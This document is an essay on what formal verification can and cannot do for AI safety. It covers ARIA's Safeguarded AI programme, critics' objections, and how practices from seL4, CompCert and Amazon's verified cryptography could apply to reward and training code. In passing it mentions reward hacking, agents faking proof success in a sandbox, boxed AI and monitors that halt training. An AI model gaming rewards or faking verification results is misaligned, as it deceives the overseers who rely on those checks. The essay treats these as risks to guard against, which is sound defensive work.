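Suppose a network controls the drain of a 100-litre tank. In the world model, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each minute and the open drain removes 3. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. It is enough to prove that the network always opens the drain when the tank holds 97 litres or more. From below 97 litres, the level can't rise past 99 in one minute, and at 97 or above, the open drain makes it fall. Today's tools could prove this about a small controller without anyone understanding how it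 works, and the specification doesn't refer to the network's intentions.

But if a storm brings in 4 litres a minute, the tank overflows and the theorem is still true. The competition's drone benchmark has the same weakness. Its world model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so a proof of stability applies to that model and is informative about a real drone only as far as the two agree.

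### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this framework since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

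The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. International agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled a project to train specialised AI for the purpose and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

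Most of the programme now concerns things that AI produces, such as software and chip designs, rather than the character of the AI itself. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann sees an urgent need there and a good precedent in seL4, which withstood long attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems are meant to follow. The funding for tools is fully committed, and the programme ends in late 2027.

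The plan still uses networks as controllers, for example of a power grid. For these, ARIA is interested in certificates that an untrusted AI can search for and a small checker can confirm. One classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that falls at every step until the system settles.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must be able to understand and audit. The programme therefore also funds research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. The open questions in its plan include how far the approach depends on the reliability and alignment of the AI doing the work.

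### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes five objections to the proposals. Its most basic premise is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered only internal software faults. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission.

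This argument is correct, and it applies equally to seL4, whose proof assumes that the hardware works. It is a strong argument against promising that an AI system will never cause harm, but a weaker one against a conditional theorem, which can remove some causes of failure and show people which assumptions they still have to check.

Dickson next argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

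In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the proposals require less than this. The reader quotes their examples, which include a DNA machine that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These have workable specifications. A DNA machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it always does so. However, that proof wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. For misinformation there may be no such list, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

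The third objection is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. When Google's researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes. A proof doesn't always need exact data, though. The tank proof works for any inflow between 1 and 2 litres, and interval arithmetic can handle such ranges. But wider ranges give weaker conclusions, and for a human brain the conclusions would probably be useless.

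Dickson also accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived. The prediction about proofs has held up well, and for software the help has come sooner than Dickson expected. For example, Google DeepMind's agents verified the compiled code of Signal's encryption library. But AI still shows little sign of producing the complete models of people and societies that the broader proposals would need.

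The last of the five objections is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine you're using matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware it runs on. Cryptographic proofs can partly solve this problem by showing that a given answer came from particular weights. They can't show that a DNA machine is wired correctly, which would take physical inspections. ARIA's plan treats the problem as unsolved.

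Hatfield-Dodds adds that model weights are "completely intractable" to reason about, since even a small language model has a few billion of them. The competition's results support this for general-purpose models. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses any proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. That goes too far, because the conclusion of such a proof can still hold after rounding if the margin is large enough. In the small network above, y is at least 0.1, and 32-bit rounding would change it by less than a millionth. The objection is more serious for deep networks and for outputs close to the limit.

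Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework of world model, specification and verifier only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He� thinks it would be better to study the threats directly. Moving the problem is useful for the tank, because engineers can measure how fast water flows in. But the world model for a chatbot that talks to millions of people would have to include those people, and predicting them is at least as hard as predicting the chatbot.

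Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. Ordinary programs won't match learned networks at the tasks networks do best, so companies will keep using networks. A system that only answers questions can also easily become one that acts if a user repeatedly asks it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

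## Which practices of verified software projects could alignment engineering adopt?

Alignment engineers could adopt some of the working habits of the teams behind seL4, CompCert and Everest even though nobody can yet prove that a language model is honest. AI safety researchers were asking about these habits years before the current models existed.

### How the comparison began

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) is an early discussion by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to keep a future human-level AI safe. MIRI worried that people misread phrases like "provably secure". For example, in 1979 Michael Rabin proved that any efficient way to break a certain encryption scheme could also be used to factor large numbers efficiently, which mathematicians believe to be very hard. The proof was sound, but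 it assumed an attacker who couldn't get chosen messages decrypted. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting such messages would have a much easier task.

MIRI expected this problem to be worse for AI, because defining "friendly" behaviour precisely takes a lot of philosophy. Its staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

They wanted proofs anyway, partly because they expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite had an independent 99.9% chance of keeping the AI's goals intact, the chance that 1,000 rewrites would all do so would be only about 37%. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2005 that proofs avoid this problem, because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the logic is consistent.

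This argument suits an AI made of code that people can reason about. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, also from October 2013, one participant roughly anticipated how AI would develop. They thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", very unlike a system designed for safety from the start.

In 2014 MIRI interviewed Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof. Klein thought that nobody could verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, and that people would have to treat it more like a person than a machine. But most of the interview was about how to build systems whose important properties are easy to check. That advice applies to the software around a neural network, even if nobody can prove anything about the network itself.

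Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. When seL4 was about to become open source, a post on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced*, suggested using it as part of the base for a "boxed" AI, one sealed off from the outside world. A commenter replied that such software is only proved to work as specified. *Provably safe systems* (2023) and Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) revived the ambition of guaranteeing safety by proof, which critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds consider unrealistic.

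### Specifications that people review separately

seL4's abstract specification describes every kernel call without the algorithms, so a reviewer can judge it without reading any C. This separation has become more useful now that AI writes proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, whose proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq and need essentially no manual review. People still have to judge the claim, which is that a program handles every input smaller than 64 MB without crashing or misusing memory. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. People wrote the contracts for the library's public functions, and an AI agent wrote the internal specifications and all the proofs.

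Reviewers can also test a specification against facts it ought to imply. s2n-bignum's developers, who maintain Amazon's library of formally verified arithmetic routines, point out that an elliptic curve defined with a mistyped constant would be very unlikely to have the right number of points. An equally simple check, that expanding zero gives zero, would have caught libcrux's wrong rounding constant.

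In a training pipeline, the specification would be a short, exact statement of each reward, reviewed by someone who didn't write the code. Engineers could cross-check the reward by confirming that when two answers are equally likely under both the old model and the new one, the answer people prefer gets the higher reward. This check would have caught the flipped reward sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment.

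### Saying what is proved and what is assumed

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of its proofs' assumptions, and people review the unproved parts of the kernel by hand. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives more detail. It says it has verified "portions" of its cryptographic library, and a 2024 table lists them by algorithm, function and processor, with 25 named caveats. For the encryption method AES-GCM, for example, the proof covers only messages whose length is a multiple of 16 bytes. Another caveat, "ToolGap", is that different tools verified neighbouring pieces of code, and nobody has proved that the tools' definitions agree.

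The s2n-bignum developers list 11 risks, what they do about each, and which of these measures are still only planned. The list includes some unflattering gaps, such as the lack of a systematic check that the resulting bytes match those in the proof when another project reassembles the code on a different system.

Kobeissi compared Amazon's verified cryptography with libcrux and found that both projects had the same types of failure but managed them very differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarises Kobeissi's paper, Amazon limits its claims, checks the proofs automatically on every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. libcrux's status page did not match the build, and Symbolic Software found that the page also contradicted a comment in one file that the proofs there had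 been only loosely checked.

Kobeissi recommends four habits:

- Publish a machine-readable list of the modules, properties and platforms with completed proofs.
- Run every proof on every change, and flag slow proofs instead of skipping them.
- Make proof scripts fail, not succeed, when full checking is switched off.
- State limitations as prominently as strengths.

The paper also describes an audit that needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The auditor finds the boundary of the proved code, checks the specification against the published standard, confirms that the proofs are sent to the solver, and checks public claims against the build settings.

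Cryspen, the other side in the libcrux dispute, accepts much of this. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that the verification status of every addition must be documented and that the company had begun to make its documentation more precise. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen promises advisories for any release with bug fixes from that month on.

### Running the checks on every change

Every change to Amazon's library must pass all its proofs, which take about 30 minutes to run. AWS (2024) reports that about 16 of the 616 changes in 2023 were proof repairs.

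A passing build is good evidence only if nothing is missing from it. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined the coding agent OpenCode's proofs about a hash library. One attempt had specifications for all 25 functions but proofs for only 11. In the same study, a build reported success although six required modules were missing, because it checked only the files that existed.

Redwood Research's test for rewards that depend on the model's reasoning is a natural check for training code. It should run whenever somebody adds or edits a training task. The system also needs a list of every task so that it can block the launch if any task lacks a test.

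### Small parts and simple designs

Everest's users adopted one component at a time, and Bhargavan's current projects also start small and gradually verify more of the code. AI developers could choose where to start by looking at past faults, as the Everest team did for Windows. Code that averages gradients across machines or passes text to a grader would be a good candidate, because it is short and its correct output can be specified exactly.

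Klein warned MIRI against "post-mortem verification", which begins after the design is fixed. Programmers who plan for a proof tend to choose designs that make it obvious why the system works. Klein's example is a log file that only one component may write to. In an ordinary system, someone would have to prove that every other program able to write files never writes to the log, or verify a complicated file system. Putting a small filter in front of the file system to block those other programs from writing to the log is much easier. Then only the filter needs a proof, provided the kernel stops programs from bypassing it.

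The same design would suit reward code. If hundreds of training tasks each read the whole record of an episode, someone has to check every task for access to the model's reasoning. A shared filter could instead remove the reasoning before any grader receives the record. The proof would then cover a few lines of code, though engineers would also have to ensure that graders can't get the original record another way.

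Klein also described a "simplex" architecture for vehicles, in which a simple, well-verified controller monitors a complex one and takes over if the vehicle leaves its safe range, for example by flying a drone home. A similar monitor could pause a training run if, for example, copies of a layer stop matching. The monitor would work only for faults that somebody can describe in advance.

### Small checkers, and tests as well

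CompCert uses an unproved program to assign registers, but accepts the result only after a proved checker approves it. AI agents that write training code could work under the same rule. But the usual case for trusting proof tools assumes that nobody is trying to fool them. The s2n-bignum developers note that proof engineers aren't adversaries, so they would trigger a bug in the programming language beneath their prover only by accident. An agent that keeps trying until something passes is more dangerous. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* therefore ran its agent in a container and searched the results for known ways of faking success. The search found none, though it can't rule out tricks that nobody has thought of.

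All of these projects kept testing their software. Ahman and colleagues report that only end-to-end tests revealed the six bugs in Everest's translator. Each time the checks run, Amazon uses random instructions to test its mathematical model of the processor against real chips, for 30 minutes on eight cores. An AI developer could run a similar test using a tiny training run whose correct result is known exactly.

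### What AI developers are known to do

Training code is mostly private, so a practice could be routine inside a company without outsiders knowing. These are the nearest public examples from 2025 and 2026:

| Practice | Nearest known example |
|---|---|
| Specification reviewed separately | OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of how their models should behave, in ordinary prose |
| List of proofs and assumptions | None known for training code, though both companies have disclosed individual faults |
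| Checks on every change | OpenAI has an automated system that finds rewards based on the reasoning; whether it checks every code change is unclear |
| Small proved components | Amazon uses proved noise generators in its privacy products |
| Untrusted work behind a small checker | Google DeepMind's agents proved Signal's encryption library correct in Lean |
| Design simplified for checking | None known for training code |
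| Testing | ByteDance replays failed workloads to find faulty GPUs; Anthropic tests its monitoring for reward hacks |

Only the testing examples and OpenAI's system clearly concern training.

Outsiders may soon be better able to check such practices. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features standard in more established industries. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members of the evaluator METR had access similar to employees'.

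### Objections

The most obvious objection is that training code changes every week, while the definition of an encryption algorithm can stay the same for years. Amazon's library is a partial answer, since it took in about 12 changes a week in 2023 with few proof repairs. But most of those changes probably didn't touch the proved algorithms, and seL4's reply capabilities show how much work a change can take when it affects a proof. AI should reduce that work, although *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* leaves open whether its proofs will be easy to maintain as the library changes, and reducing the computation needed for proofs is still on OSS-Verify's list of future work.

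Requirements that change slowly are better targets for proof than the whole pipeline, because proving the whole pipeline correct each week would take too much work for the benefit. For example, the rule that reward must not depend on the model's reasoning stays the same however often engineers rewrite the graders.

A harder problem is that no standard defines the goals of alignment, such as honesty in a model. Apple was able to publish its new encryption code with proofs that it follows two US federal standards, FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. Everest's work on Hyper-V shows that a team can sometimes write a missing specification itself, but that team could compare its specification with the old parser's definite answers. The same approach works for parts of training that have exact answers, such as averaging gradients, but not for honesty.

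Proving code correct also takes time away from research on the alignment method. Suppose a training run has a 40% chance of failing because the method is inadequate and, independently, a 5% chance of failing because of a coding fault. Its chance of success is 57%. Perfect code would raise that to 60%, while reducing the method's chance of failure to 30% would raise it to 66.5%. Klein, drawing on the computer scientist John Rushby, told MIRI that verification is most useful where people can state the requirements precisely, and may not be worthwhile where even the best possible system would often be wrong.

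The numbers support prioritising research on the method only if improving the method and improving its code take about the same effort. Redwood estimated that a fairly reliable process to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward calculation would take a couple of person-weeks, whereas the seL4 proof took about 25 person-years. Coding errors can also make a good alignment method look bad when researchers test it by training models. Quick checks are therefore worth adopting now, but the time needed for a long proof has to be weighed against other research.

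Whenever a company calls its code "verified", it could state which property it has proved, for which code, and under what assumptions. Without those details, the word can mislead. *ShannonProver* (2026), which presents an AI system for cryptographic proofs, warns that users may take an accepted proof as an unconditional guarantee about a deployed system. The risk is greater when the deployed system is an AI, because "verified training code" sounds much like "verified AI".

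### A one-page statement for reward code

a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* offers a convenient vocabulary for such a statement. "Proven" means that a proof assistant derived the claim, "checked" that a tool compares things and rejects a mismatch, "tested" that a program tried selected examples, and "trusted" that the claim simply assumes something works.

Imagine a laboratory about to train a model on 1,200 tasks. In 1,140 of them, a shared filter removes the reasoning before grading. The other 60 are older and send the whole episode to their graders. As in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, the reward R is a score r minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The statement could look like this:

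| Claim about this version of the reward code | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser receives R = r − β · log(π/ρ) | Proven | Ignores rounding |
| In the 1,140 filtered tasks, changing the reasoning never changes the reward | Proven | Assumes graders can't get the reasoning another way; doesn't cover thinking that the model does in its answer |
| Every task uses the filter or is on the list of 60 exceptions | Checked at launch | Relies on a complete list of tasks |
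| The source code in use is the version in the proofs | Checked at launch | Doesn't cover the compiler |
| In the 60 older tasks, replacing the reasoning doesn't change the reward | Tested on 500 random episodes | Can miss rare faults |
| Graders give high scores to the behaviour that the developers want | Trusted | People often disagree about which answer is better |
| The compiler, GPUs and proof assistant work correctly | Trusted | Needs separate checks during training |

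A reviewer should look first at the row about the 60 older tasks. If replacing the reasoning always exposes a fault, a test of 500 episodes would miss a fault that affected 1% of these tasks' episodes only about once in 150 attempts, but it would miss one that affected 0.01% about 95% of the time. The laboratory could move those tasks behind the filter before training, or accept the risk and say so.

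A program should generate the task counts and version numbers from the build, so that the statement can't stop matching the code as libcrux's status page did. If a programmer adds a task without the filter, the launch check fails until someone connects the filter or approves a 61st exception. A named person should have that job, since Redwood suspects that Anthropic had nobody doing it.
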